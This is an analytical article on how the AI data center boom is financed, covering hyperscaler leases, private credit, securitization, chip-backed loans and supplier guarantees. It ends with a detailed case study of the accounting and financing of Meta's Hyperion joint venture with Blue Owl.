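Microsoft and Oracle account for much of the growth. 9fin, a credit news service, reports that Microsoft's lease commitments outside its balance sheet rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year. Oracle's rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in the quarter that ended in November 2025. If Oracle's total has not fallen since, Microsoft and Oracle, which have the highest and lowest credit ratings of the five companies, together hold more than half of the $1.1 trillion.

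Oracle's unrecorded leases are far larger than its recorded ones. In the same accounts, Oracle listed $16.3 billion of long-term liabilities for operating leases (ordinary rentals, as opposed to finance leases) and $100 billion of long-term borrowing. The rent due on the unrecorded leases was more than twice the sum of those two figures. TechRadar quotes Oracle's disclosure that the new leases would generally last 15 to 19 years and begin by its 2028 financial year. These long terms make Oracle's commitments less likely than Meta's to be understated through renewal options, but also harder to exit.

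These figures strongly support Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that reported debt understates what the companies owe. They are weaker evidence that the obligations are hidden, since Moody's found the totals in public accounts. Investors have more trouble estimating which leases the companies will renew and what their guarantees could cost.

Besides leases, Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion of off-balance-sheet agreements by seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, to buy chips, memory and other goods. Axios notes that companies could, in theory, renegotiate some of these commitments.

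### Bonds and leases compared

| | Bonds, with the company owning the building | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually lower for a company with strong credit | Usually higher, because the rent must cover the landlord's financing and profit |
| Flexibility | The company can refit, sell or borrow against the building | The company can leave when the lease ends, but cannot sell or borrow against the building |
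| Visibility | The debt is on the balance sheet from the start | The lease is only in the notes until it begins |
| If demand falls | The company owns a building worth less and still owes the debt | The company owes rent until the lease ends, and then the landlord has an empty building |

The cost of either method also depends on when a company uses it. The Hyperion bonds yielded 6.58 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Meta's own 30-year bonds yielded roughly 7.5 percent, assuming Treasury yields had barely moved since Microsoft's sale. Meta paid extra for the Hyperion structure but fixed its financing cost before rates rose.

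The length of the lease mostly determines who loses when demand falls. Suppose that three years after Millbrook's $40 million hall opens, its value and its market rent both fall by half. If Millbrook had sold bonds and built the hall itself, it would lose $20 million. With the ten-year lease, it could sublet the hall for $2.5 million a year, half of what it pays, and would lose $17.5 million over the remaining seven years. With the four-year lease and no guarantee, it would lose $2.5 million and leave, and the landlord would bear the rest of the loss. A lender to the landlord therefore has to examine the length of the lease as carefully as the tenant's credit rating.

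## Loans backed by buildings, contracts and chips

The landlords who build for hyperscalers and AI labs also have to raise money, and if they default, their lenders can usually claim only a single project's building, chips or promised rent. Van Nieuwerburgh's warning about leverage applies mainly to this kind of lending.

### Bank construction loans

A construction loan pays for a data center before it earns any income. The borrower, usually a special-purpose vehicle that the developer owns, draws the money in stages as the work proceeds. The bank can seize the land and the unfinished building if the borrower defaults, and it normally wants a signed lease before it lends. But the tenant owes no rent until the building opens, so the bank depends on builders, equipment suppliers and the power company to deliver on time.

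The borrower plans to refinance the construction loan once the data center is open and earning rent, because lenders then face less risk and accept a lower interest rate. Callanan and Seligson (2025) reported in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* that projects under construction at the end of 2025 would need to refinance in three to five years. Construction loans usually carry floating rates, so a rise in interest rates before the refinancing can make the project more expensive.

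Large banks dominate mortgage lending on data centers. Gete and Mercader (2026), in *Datacenter Mortgages and the Originate-to-Distribute Model*, counted more than $110 billion of new American data center mortgages over about four years, on both finished buildings and building sites. Most of the money came from banks that often sell the loans they make, a group that includes JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Some loans were for $3 billion to $7 billion and each covered several data centers.

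Some developers want to borrow more than their buildings cost. Two private lenders told Callanan and Seligson about such requests, including one for 150 percent of the construction cost. The developer argued that the building would be worth much more once the rent started. For that loan to stay within 75 percent of the building's value, the finished data center would have to be worth twice what it cost to build. The loan may never have been made, but the request shows how much "75 percent leverage" depends on who values the building.

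### Joint ventures with funds and property companies

Lenders want someone else to take the first loss, so a project also needs equity. Infrastructure funds, private equity firms and real estate investment trusts (REITs, companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders) supply much of it. These investors have no collateral and no repayment date, but they can sell their stake.

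In a joint venture, the technology company keeps part of the equity. BIS describes a common version in which an entity set up for the purpose buys or develops the data center, often in partnership with a private credit firm. At Hyperion, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent.

Funds also buy entire data center companies. In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh lists 20 large owners worldwide with about 37 gigawatts of capacity between them. Companies that are publicly traded or belong to a listed REIT account for only about a quarter of that. The largest on the list is Aligned Data Centers, with 5 gigawatts. Its owners are BlackRock's infrastructure business and a consortium that includes Microsoft, which rents data centers, and Nvidia, which sells chips for them. In early 2026, the investment firm KKR and the Singaporean telephone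 company Singtel bought another company on the list, STT GDC, which has 1.6 gigawatts.

Hyperscalers have reasons besides saving cash to work with these owners. In his slides, Van Nieuwerburgh cites speed, since leasing existing capacity is faster than building, and uncertainty about how much and what kind of computing the company will need. Some leases also offer accounting and tax advantages. Jeffrey Shell of the property firm CBRE told Callanan and Seligson that hyperscalers were starting to use synthetic leases, which limit the liabilities on a company's balance sheet but still let it deduct the building's depreciation from its taxable income.

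### Private credit

Private credit funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. In *Financing the digital economy*, Doerr (2026) explains that private credit helped finance technology companies after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets. Those companies often had few buildings or machines to offer as collateral. A data center also offers lenders a building and a tenant, which should make the loan easier to assess, although the amounts are far larger.

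Outstanding private credit loans had reached almost $2.5 trillion by 2025, according to BIS estimates reported in EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Technology companies' share of direct lending in the United States doubled from 22 percent in 2010 to 44 percent, or more than $1 trillion, in 2025. Most of that is unrelated to data centers. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh put the private credit in data centers at $200 to $250 billion, which would be 8 to 10 percent of the $2.5 trillion.

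The five largest private credit firms have 60 to 70 percent of the market, and the next ten have another 20 to 25 percent, according to the same slides. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that these firms have a lot of uninvested money, do not mind complicated deals and like lending to tenants with strong credit ratings, which makes a data center leased to a hyperscaler a good fit.

The interest rate depends more on who promises to pay than on what kind of investor provides the loan. In Anthropic's chip deal, the largest guaranteed tranche pays 5.75 percent and the unguaranteed one pays 8.5 percent, while the Hyperion bonds, which rely on Meta's rent and guarantee, pay 6.58 percent. Loan lengths range from five years for Anthropic's chip lease to about 24 years for Hyperion.

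Hyperion also shows that the line between private credit and corporate bonds is blurred. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* cites the Financial Times for the claim that private credit funds lent the project $27 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the same money a corporate bond issue, and EconoTimes notes that the bond manager PIMCO was among the buyers. Reclassifying this one deal would change a $200 billion estimate of private credit by more than an eighth.

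### Securitization

Securitization usually comes after the building is finished, when rent can repay the bonds. The bonds come in layers with different levels of risk, as in Anthropic's chip deal, and insurers and pension funds buy many of them. The owner of the data centers gets its money back early and can use it to build more.

The two main types are asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Callahan (2026) explains the differences in *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*, written for the Structured Finance Association, an industry group.

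| | Asset-backed securities (ABS) | Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual collateral | A varied portfolio of data centers | One data center, one campus or a defined group |
| Adding to the deal | The owner can add data centers and sell more bonds over time | Less common |
| Repayment | An expected date, after which the terms push the owner to refinance or pay down debt | Little along the way and a large final payment |
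| Average deal | About $600 million | About $1.2 billion |

Being able to change the collateral is convenient for owners, but it can deter some bond investors. Michelle Russell-Dowe of the investment firm Schroders told Callanan and Seligson that her team avoids structures in which the assets can change every few years, because they are hard to assess.

Suppose the vehicle that owns Millbrook's $40 million hall borrows $36 million for five years at 7 percent, with payments set as if it had 20 years to repay. It pays about $3.4 million a year and collects $5 million in rent. If it has no other costs, its debt service coverage ratio, which is a project's yearly cash flow divided by the interest and principal due that year, is almost 1.5, so the loan looks comfortable. But after five years the vehicle owes a large final payment, or "balloon", of about $31 million, and Millbrook's ten-year lease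 has only $25 million of rent left. The investors will get all their money back only if someone refinances the loan or buys the hall, and whoever does so has to expect the hall to have a tenant after year ten.

Securitization is growing quickly from a low base. Callahan cites Barclays figures showing that outstanding data center securities rose from $4 billion in 2020 to $61 billion in 2026. A banker at IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025* (2025) put the total at roughly $50 billion. Trimont, which collects payments on such loans, wrote in CREFC World (2026) that the data center asset-backed securities (ABS) it handles grew from about $5 billion to almost $13 billion during 2025. It had heard that ABS would remain more popular than commercial mortgage-backed securities, which would make up around 30 percent of the volume.

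Spreads on these loans vary widely with the tenants, the leverage and the length of the deal, and overlap with those on both investment-grade and riskier corporate bonds.

Large AI campuses do not fit easily into this market. The building and power supply for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion, so debt covering 75 percent of that would be almost $2 billion, well above the average for either type. Callahan writes that corporate bonds have largely paid for single-tenant AI data centers, often before completion, while securitization has mostly financed portfolios of finished data centers. So the record of data center ABS so far is weak evidence of how a securitized AI campus would perform.

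Callahan also reports that Barclays calculated that if the total reached $180 billion by the end of 2028, data centers would back roughly 20 percent of the ABS in the market for less common assets and 15 percent of the CMBS tied to a single property or borrower. Scott Wilcoxen of JPMorgan told Callanan and Seligson that AI projects had grown too large for any one of CMBS, ABS or privately placed project bonds to absorb, and would need all three.

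### Loans secured on chips

A lender can also take the chips as collateral and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The typical borrower is a "neocloud", a company such as CoreWeave that specializes in renting out AI computing capacity. In other deals, such as Anthropic's, a special-purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases them to the user.

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh compares lending against chips to aircraft leasing, in which investors have long lent against expensive equipment. He thinks the comparison is imperfect because chips have shorter useful lives and their value depends on how AI models develop. His slides put the life of a GPU at four to six years, against 30 to 35 years for the equipment that converts a data center's power, so a lender could reasonably make a much longer loan against the power equipment.

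Chips lose value quickly, so the lender's risk depends heavily on the repayment schedule. A lender might provide $3.2 million, or 80 percent of the price, for a $4 million rack that loses half its value in two years. If the borrower repays in equal parts over four years, after two years it owes $1.6 million on a rack worth $2 million, and the loan is still 80 percent of the rack's value. If the whole loan is due at the end, the borrower still owes $3.2 million, and selling the rack would cover less than two-thirds of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh found both kinds of schedule in chip-backed deals.

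Lenders have become much more willing to make these loans. According to abhcm, in *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, CoreWeave's cost of borrowing against equipment fell from about 15 percent to under 6 percent in less than three years. The newer debt, from March 2026, was rated A, which lets cautious investors such as pension funds and insurers buy it. The Hyperion bonds already had an A+ rating five months earlier, though they paid for a building, so abhcm goes too far in describing the March debt as the moment when AI infrastructure debt moved beyond private credit funds.

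CoreWeave itself was not nearly that safe. In February, Standard & Poor's rated the company B+, four steps below investment grade. The loan's better rating must come from how the deal separates the collateral from the rest of the company and, presumably, from the customers who have contracted to use the chips. If so, these lenders rely on a contract at least as much as on hardware, and a chip-backed loan to a neocloud without such a contract would still be expensive.

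Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets, according to Chicago Booth. The June vehicle for Anthropic raised almost the same amount in a single deal. The $35 billion probably doesn't include that deal, because the vehicle's tenant is an AI lab rather than a specialist computing company. If so, adding it would roughly double the total.

### Finance and guarantees from chip suppliers

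A chip maker can help its customers borrow without lending them anything. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy data center capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. The deal runs through early 2032 and is worth $6.3 billion, or about $1 billion a year. CoreWeave's lenders could then count on some income even if its customers left, and Nvidia could sell more chips. According to interest.co.nz, Nvidia's support has allowed thinly capitalized cloud companies to raise private money on attractive terms.

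Nvidia promised to buy computing capacity, and a chip that is sure to earn rent is worth more to a lender. In the Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the school, describes Nvidia as guaranteeing the value of its own hardware. The effect is similar, although Nvidia did not promise to buy back chips at a set price.

Hepp criticizes Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chip debt more sharply, because Broadcom is most likely to have to pay when demand for AI computing, and so for its own chips, is falling. Hepp compares this to the insurers that guaranteed complicated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and could not pay when many of those bonds defaulted at once. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because those insurers did little besides guarantee debt, while Broadcom also has a large software business. Still, Broadcom's guarantee is worth less in a general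 AI downturn than its current credit rating suggests.

Guarantees do not count toward anyone's outstanding debt. Hepp concludes that supplier finance and guarantees are growing and that nobody can measure them reliably.

### How much each channel supplies

Van Nieuwerburgh uses a Morgan Stanley forecast from the summer of 2025, which put the cost of hyperscalers' extra computing capacity at $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. The companies' own cash flow would cover about $1.4 trillion, and outside investors would cover the other $1.5 trillion. Callahan describes the $2.9 trillion as a worldwide total.

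Hepp's figures show how much debt existed in 2026. The two sets therefore measure different things and can't be meaningfully subtracted, but they show where the forecast differs from the market.

| Channel | Morgan Stanley: new money, 2025–2028 | Chicago Booth: outstanding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Corporate debt | $200 billion | $520 billion (hyperscaler bonds) |
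| Securitization | $150 billion | $60 billion |
| Project and data center loans | Not listed separately | $250 billion |
| Specialists' loans against chips and other assets | Not listed separately | $35 billion |
| Supplier finance and guarantees | Not listed separately | Not measured |

Every figure in the middle column is a forecast. Hepp describes the $200 billion for private credit in the right-hand column as his own estimate. He presents the other amounts in that column as debt he identified, though he rounds them. The securitization figure is the most reliable, because Barclays' separate count is almost identical. Van Nieuwerburgh's range of $200 to $250 billion gives some support to the private credit estimate, but neither he nor Hepp had a full list of loans to count.

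Private credit is thus the largest item in the forecast, and the amount lent so far is one of the least certain figures. If funds lent $250 billion between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they would need to lend another $550 billion by the end of 2028 to meet the forecast, or about $200 billion a year. That is possible in a market of $2.5 trillion, but it would be a rapid increase. So far, the hyperscalers have relied more on ordinary bonds than Morgan Stanley expected.

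The forecast's list of debts omits bank construction loans, although Hepp finds $250 billion of project and data center loans. This is possibly because longer-term debt later repays the construction loans, so including both would count the funding for the same building twice. Omitting them makes sense for a four-year total, but it hides the banks' exposure until the loans are repaid.

Bloomberg counted at least $175 billion of American data center credit deals in roughly the first eleven months of 2025, more than Gete and Mercader's four-year mortgage total, so mortgages are evidently only part of the lending. To identify the mortgages, S&P Global (2026) had to match data centers to property records by their coordinates, which can differ between databases.

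Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast implies much more borrowing than Morgan Stanley's. In the October version of his paper, he lowered the estimated cost from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP a year, according to EconoTimes. He also raised the capacity he expects by 2032 from 183 gigawatts to 188, and he doesn't explain the change in either version. Even the lower total averages about $1.1 trillion a year in the United States alone, while Morgan Stanley's forecast averages $725 billion a year worldwide. If debt covered 40 percent of both totals, the share Morgan Stanley assumes, Van Nieuwerburgh's buildout would need about $450 billion of new debt a year and Morgan Stanley's about $290 billion.

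### Leverage overall and leverage on the buildings

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the average debt share of 40 percent understates the heavy borrowing against the buildings. The hyperscalers spend much of their own cash on chips and other computing equipment, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power supply.

His slides divide the $2.9 trillion into $1.3 trillion for data centers and $1.6 trillion for computing equipment. In the table, he simplifies by assuming that all the hyperscalers' cash goes into equipment, that corporate debt pays for the rest of the equipment, and that all other funding goes into buildings.

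| Source of money | Buildings and power | Computing equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | – | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Outside equity | $350 billion | – | $350 billion |
| Corporate debt | – | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Private credit | $800 billion | – | $800 billion |
| Securitization | $150 billion | – | $150 billion |
| **Total** | **$1,300 billion** | **$1,600 billion** | **$2,900 billion** |
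| **Debt as a share of the total** | **73%** | **13%** | **40%** |

The 73 percent is within Van Nieuwerburgh's range of 70 to 80 percent, which he also considers normal for project finance and property lending. But it depends on an assumption about what the hyperscalers spend their cash on. If they put $300 billion of it into buildings, and private lenders financed $300 billion of equipment instead, debt would pay for only half the cost of the buildings. If all the debt went into buildings, the figure would be 88 percent. It could also be higher than 73 percent if banks lent part of the $350 billion that the table treats as outside equity.

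The arrangement by itself leaves total debt at 40 percent, but it changes how large a loss the owners can absorb before the lenders lose money. If the buildings in the table lost 30 percent of their value, or $390 billion, the loss would exceed the $350 billion of equity in them. A company that owned everything in the table would have $1.75 trillion of equity to absorb the same loss. A long lease or a guarantee from the tenant can restore some of that protection for lenders to a separate building, so the building's leverage overstates their risk when the tenant is financially strong and firmly committed.

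Chip-backed lending could narrow the gap Van Nieuwerburgh describes between leverage on buildings and leverage on equipment. As investors lend more against equipment, its leverage will rise toward that of the buildings. The overall share of debt would then exceed 40 percent, which would be unwelcome, though the average would be closer to the actual leverage on each type of asset.

### Whether lenders check loans less carefully when they plan to sell them

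A bank that makes a loan and then sells it earns a fee up front and passes most of the risk to the buyer. Suppose a bank lends the $36 million for Millbrook's hall and charges a 1 percent fee, or $360,000. If the borrower defaults and the hall sells for $26 million, the bank loses $10 million if it kept the whole loan, but $1 million if it sold nine-tenths of it. Selling the loan therefore gives the bank much less reason to spend money on checking the hall. Economists call this the "originate-to-distribute" model, and research has linked it to careless mortgage lending before 2008.

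Gete and Mercader tested whether something similar is happening with data centers. They are economists at IE University in Spain, and Van Nieuwerburgh, whom they thank for comments, cites their work as early evidence. They started with about 1,850 American data centers in a commercial property database and found mortgage records for 550. They then gave each bank a score from its regulatory accounts:

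score = − z(loans) + z(trading assets) + z(repurchase agreements)

Each item is a share of the bank's total assets, and z is how many standard deviations the bank is from that year's average. Repurchase agreements are short-term borrowing and lending against securities. A bank that holds few loans and trades a lot gets a high score. The economists classed the top fifth of banks as oriented toward selling loans. These banks kept about 40 percent of their assets in loans, compared with 70 percent at the others.

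Data centers financed by the high-scoring banks had about 3.4 times as much debt per square foot as those financed by all other lenders, 3.6 times as much relative to rent and 3.4 times as much relative to value. The comparison adjusts for the building's size, the type of tenancy, property taxes, local economic conditions, the state and the year of the loan. Borrowers from a bank with a score one standard deviation higher were also 6 percentage points more likely to be specialized data center landlords, which have little other income. The extra leverage was concentrated in loans to those landlords, although this result is statistically weaker.

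Gete and Mercader ruled out several benign explanations for the difference. It shrank to roughly a factor of two when they compared only banks and only similar properties. It remained when they left out the 16 largest banks, so size alone does not explain it. They got similar results when they used banks' accounts from 2021, before data center lending took off, to predict which banks would be oriented toward selling loans. They found no clear effect when they applied the same method to loans from 2015 to 2019.

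A harder objection is that the high-scoring banks may finance more expensive buildings. An AI hall holds far more power and cooling per square foot than an older data center, and Van Nieuwerburgh measures building costs by power capacity, at $11 million per megawatt. The economists list adjustments for floor area but not for power capacity or the tenant's credit rating. Property taxes may capture some of the difference. Gete and Mercader also calculate that unmeasured features would have to matter more than four times as much as all the measured ones to explain away the result. That is usually reassuring, but power capacity could be unusually important here because a modern AI rack uses 14 to 28 times as much power as a conventional one.

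The measure of property value does not solve this problem. The economists use the highest of three estimates: the tax assessment, a value based on the rent for the bare building, and the value of the land. Each could badly undervalue an expensive new data center. The typical loan in their sample was 60 percent of the property's value, which is plausible, but the highest was almost 370 times the value. No bank would knowingly make such a loan, so some of the valuations must be wrong. Using logarithms and two other measures of debt reduces the effect of these extreme cases, but those measures, debt per square foot and debt relative to bare-building rent, have the same problem with power.

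The study also identifies what kind of bank made each loan, but not whether the bank sold it. It has no data on defaults because the boom is too recent. High leverage can result from careless checking or from a careful judgment that the tenant is safe. Gete and Mercader acknowledge both gaps, and their wording has become more cautious. In the March version, *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, they wrote that banks more likely to sell loans had "significantly weaker underwriting standards". In June they wrote that the patterns were "consistent with" the incentive problem.

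There is good evidence that banks which tend to sell their loans lend more per square foot of data center and lend to more specialized landlords. The evidence that they check those loans less carefully is only suggestive. A useful next test would add each building's power capacity and its tenant's credit rating to the comparison, and it would not have to wait for borrowers to default.

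## Meta's Hyperion data center as a worked example

Hyperion is Van Nieuwerburgh's main example of a technology company using a data center without reporting the debt that pays for it. Meta is building the campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. He describes the deal in the March draft, and readers can check most of his figures against documents from Meta and its partners.

### How Meta and Blue Owl divided the project

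Meta was the sole owner until October 2025, when it moved the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl. Meta (2025) announced that the funds would own 80 percent and Meta 20 percent.

Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Blue Owl bought its stake for about $2.5 billion and that the venture, named Beignet, then raised $27 billion of debt against assets of about $30 billion. These figures are consistent, because subtracting the debt from the assets leaves about $3 billion of equity, and Blue Owl's 80 percent share of that is about $2.4 billion.

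The $2.5 billion is more likely the equity behind Blue Owl's borrowing than the amount Meta received. PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt* describes a special-purpose vehicle with $27 billion of debt and $2.5 billion of equity. According to the announcement, Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion into the venture and Meta took out about $3 billion. If Meta's land and construction work were worth $4.75 billion, taking out $3 billion would have left it with $1.75 billion in the venture, which is 20 percent of the combined $8.75 billion. Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of the year.

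Beignet also seems to be the company that holds Blue Owl's 80 percent stake in the joint venture, not the venture itself. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* names Beignet Investor LLC as the issuer of $27.3 billion of debt. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advised some of the buyers, describes the money as capital that Blue Owl's funds would invest in the venture. If so, Meta's 20 percent is outside Beignet, and Beignet's leverage is about 92 percent, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 90 percent.

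Beignet raised about $8 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the construction bill. The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, and Blue Owl's 80 percent share is $21.6 billion. Much of the extra $8 billion presumably pays interest, at about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. The debt slightly exceeds the cost of the whole campus without its chips, so the lenders have to rely more on Meta's promises than on the buildings.

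Pimco initially held about $18 billion of the bonds, and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Together they held over three-quarters of the issue. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

### What Meta promised

Van Nieuwerburgh describes five successive four-year leases, running from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. Meta is firmly committed only to the first lease on each building and can leave part or all of the campus at each renewal date, although Van Nieuwerburgh writes that it "has committed to" all five. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta puts the rent for the first leases at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

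That rent would not repay the bonds. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years, it would need about $2.5 billion a year, or 80 percent of Meta's rent. When the first leases ended in 2033, it would still owe about $24 billion, almost nine-tenths of what it borrowed. The lenders are relying on Meta to renew the leases or to cover the loss if it leaves.

The residual value guarantee covers the second possibility. Meta guarantees that the campus will be worth at least a set amount during its first 16 years of operation. This amount starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time. After 16 years, only the fifth lease remains, and it runs until the bonds mature.

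Suppose that in 2033 Meta decides not to renew the lease on one building. The rent is $600 million a year and the guaranteed value is $5 billion (both amounts are invented).

| Value of the building in 2033 | Meta's guarantee payment | Building value plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | None | $6 billion |
| $5 billion | None | $5 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |

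Staying for another four years would cost Meta $2.4 billion in rent. If the building were worth $3 billion, leaving would cost $2 billion, so for $400 million more Meta could keep using the building while the guaranteed value fell. If the building were worth $1 billion, leaving would cost much more than staying, and Meta would probably renew even if it had little use for the space.

The right to leave is therefore valuable to Meta mainly if its own plans change while other companies still want data centers. In an industry-wide slump, Meta would have to pay heavily to leave. For lenders, this makes Meta's guarantee a good substitute for a 20-year lease, although the guarantee is worthless if Meta cannot pay.

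The exact protection depends on terms that Meta has not disclosed in its accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a sale in which Meta pays the difference if the price falls below the guaranteed minimum. In its accounts, Meta refers instead to the building's fair value and says it owes the money only if "certain other conditions are met". It does not list those conditions there or give a schedule for the decline in the guaranteed amount.

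### Why neither the later leases nor the guarantee is a recorded liability

Meta will record the first leases in 2029, when it gains control of the buildings. It applies a separate test to each of the other obligations:

| Obligation | When Meta must record it | Why it has not done so |
|---|---|---|
| Rent under later leases | When renewal is "reasonably certain" | Meta has kept the option to leave |
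| Guarantee payment | When payment is probable | Meta judges that it is not |

Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a form of "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that Meta gains by structuring an obligation to fit the wording of a rule. He argues that Meta is certain to incur one of the two liabilities, because it must either renew the lease and pay rent or leave and pay on the guarantee.

It is slightly too strong to say that Meta must owe either rent or a guarantee payment, because it would owe neither if it left when the building was worth more than the guaranteed amount. But the problem Van Nieuwerburgh describes can arise even without that certainty. Suppose Meta sees a 60 percent chance of renewing, a 30 percent chance of leaving and owing a guarantee payment, and a 10 percent chance of leaving without owing anything. Renewal falls below the 70 percent that Moody's treats as reasonably certain,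 and a guarantee payment is unlikely. Meta would therefore record nothing for either, despite a 90 percent chance of owing one or the other.

At an interest rate of 5.5 percent and a constant rent, the first leases would appear as a liability of about $11 billion on opening day, compared with about $37 billion for twenty years of rent.

The two separate tests have a reasonable defense. Meta cannot both renew a lease and leave the same building, so recording the full rent and the full guarantee would count one risk twice. Meta may also be truthful when it says it doesn't know how much computing capacity it will want in 2037. A better rule might require a company to record at least the cheaper of the two outcomes when one of them is very likely. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh makes a milder request for fuller disclosure of renewal options and guarantees.

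### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

To consolidate an entity is to add all its assets and debts to the parent company's own accounts. Usually the majority owner does this. Owning 20 percent does not settle the question here, because US accounting rules have another test for entities with very little equity or with owners who lack the usual control. Accountants call these "variable interest entities". A company must consolidate one if it meets both of these conditions:

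- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It could bear losses or receive benefits that are significant to the entity.

Meta meets the second condition. As of March 2026, it put its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, equal to 78 percent of its reported long-term debt.

| Part of Meta's maximum loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Its 20 percent stake | $2.4 billion |
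| Rent under the first leases | $12.3 billion |
| Money it still has to put in (the remainder) | $3.3 billion |
| Guarantee | $28 billion |

Meta could lose the full amount only if the campus became worthless, and even then the guaranteed value would probably have fallen by the time Meta left. Still, *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the financial magazine IFR, asks how a deal can be off the balance sheet when Meta is "so clearly on risk". Exposure alone does not require consolidation, and Meta avoids it by arguing that it does not meet the first condition.

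The argument depends on which activities matter most. Meta concluded that these are the decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings after it leaves, and that it has no power over them. Its own role is to manage the construction and the property and provide administrative services.

Meta's position is defensible because the venture will receive steady rent while Meta stays, so its owners' biggest choices come after Meta leaves. Any large tenant can hurt its landlord by moving out, but accountants do not treat every large tenant as the owner. The position also fits Meta's view of the leases, since finding new tenants would hardly matter if Meta were sure to stay until 2049.

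The case against starts with Meta's control of the campus, which it is building, will run and will occupy as the only tenant. Nobody will look for a new tenant unless Meta decides to leave. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) adds that Meta knows how to run data centers, whereas Blue Owl's business is investing. Because of the guarantee, Meta would also bear much of the loss if Blue Owl managed a sale badly, unlike an ordinary tenant.

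Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a part of the accounts that required difficult judgment, and called the question "especially challenging". IFR describes the listing as a sign that the decision was borderline, and EY did not find that Meta had broken the rules. The IFR column also hints that a client as important as Meta may influence its auditor, but offers no evidence that this happened.

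Consolidating the venture alone might not bring the bonds onto Meta's balance sheet. If Beignet is a separate company that owns Blue Owl's share, Meta would have to consolidate Beignet too. In either case, Meta's treatment looks acceptable under a rule about control, but control is a poor guide to who will lose money. An analyst estimating how much Meta could owe should start with the $46 billion in the notes to its accounts.

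### The price of keeping the debt off the balance sheet

Beignet's bonds yielded 6.58 percent, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta would have paid at least one percentage point less on its own ordinary bonds. One point on $27.3 billion is $273 million a year in extra interest. His total of more than $5 billion is about right for the life of the bonds, since the extra interest would be about $4.4 billion if Beignet repaid the debt in equal yearly amounts from 2029 and about $6.4 billion if it repaid everything at the end.

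Much of this cost is far in the future, so it is smaller in today's money. It comes to a little under $3 billion if repayment is gradual.

The extra percentage point may also have been more than investors needed. Beignet sold the bonds at face value, and within about a week they were trading above 110 percent of face value, giving Pimco a paper profit of about $2 billion. By a rough calculation, a buyer at 110 percent would earn about 5.6 percent a year, close to what Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid to borrow in its own name. So in the autumn of 2025, most of the premium may have compensated the first buyers for taking on a huge and unfamiliar deal rather than for a lasting difference in risk.

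Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta gained far more than it paid, because the deal protected its credit rating and, above all, its share price. His leverage figures imply that Meta was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so an increase of a third of 1 percent in its value would cover a $5 billion cost.

But Van Nieuwerburgh does not estimate the gain, and there are reasons to think it was small. According to the March draft, Meta's leverage at the end of 2025 was 25 percent using the book value of equity and 4 percent using the market value. Adding the $27.3 billion would have raised those figures to a little over 30 percent and about 6 percent. Shareholders can also find the deal in Meta's accounts, and it became more conspicuous after EY flagged it.

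The benefit to Meta's credit rating is doubtful too. Moody's already counts leases as debt, and in February it criticized the hyperscalers' disclosures in a report that discussed Hyperion. IFR argues that Meta had enough room to borrow and attracted unnecessary scrutiny by making the deal so complicated.

Meta gave other reasons for the arrangement. It stressed speed and flexibility in its announcement, and its chief financial officer, Susan Li, praised its partner's strength in infrastructure investment. Flexibility is a real benefit, at least while other companies want the buildings. Meta also received $3 billion at once and avoided paying for four-fifths of the construction. There is good evidence that Meta paid extra for this arrangement. It is plausible but unproven that a higher share price was the main return on that money.

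### How the deal changed in 2026

In July 2026, Meta announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts and that the expected development cost had risen to $50 billion. Meta will own the expansion alone, outside the joint venture, according to 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026).

If the $50 billion includes the original $27 billion, Meta will pay about $23 billion for the expansion. That is less than $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with $13 billion for the first part, so the two totals may not cover the same things. Either way, Meta was willing to own a very large data center directly, which counts against the idea that it avoids heavy infrastructure whenever it can.

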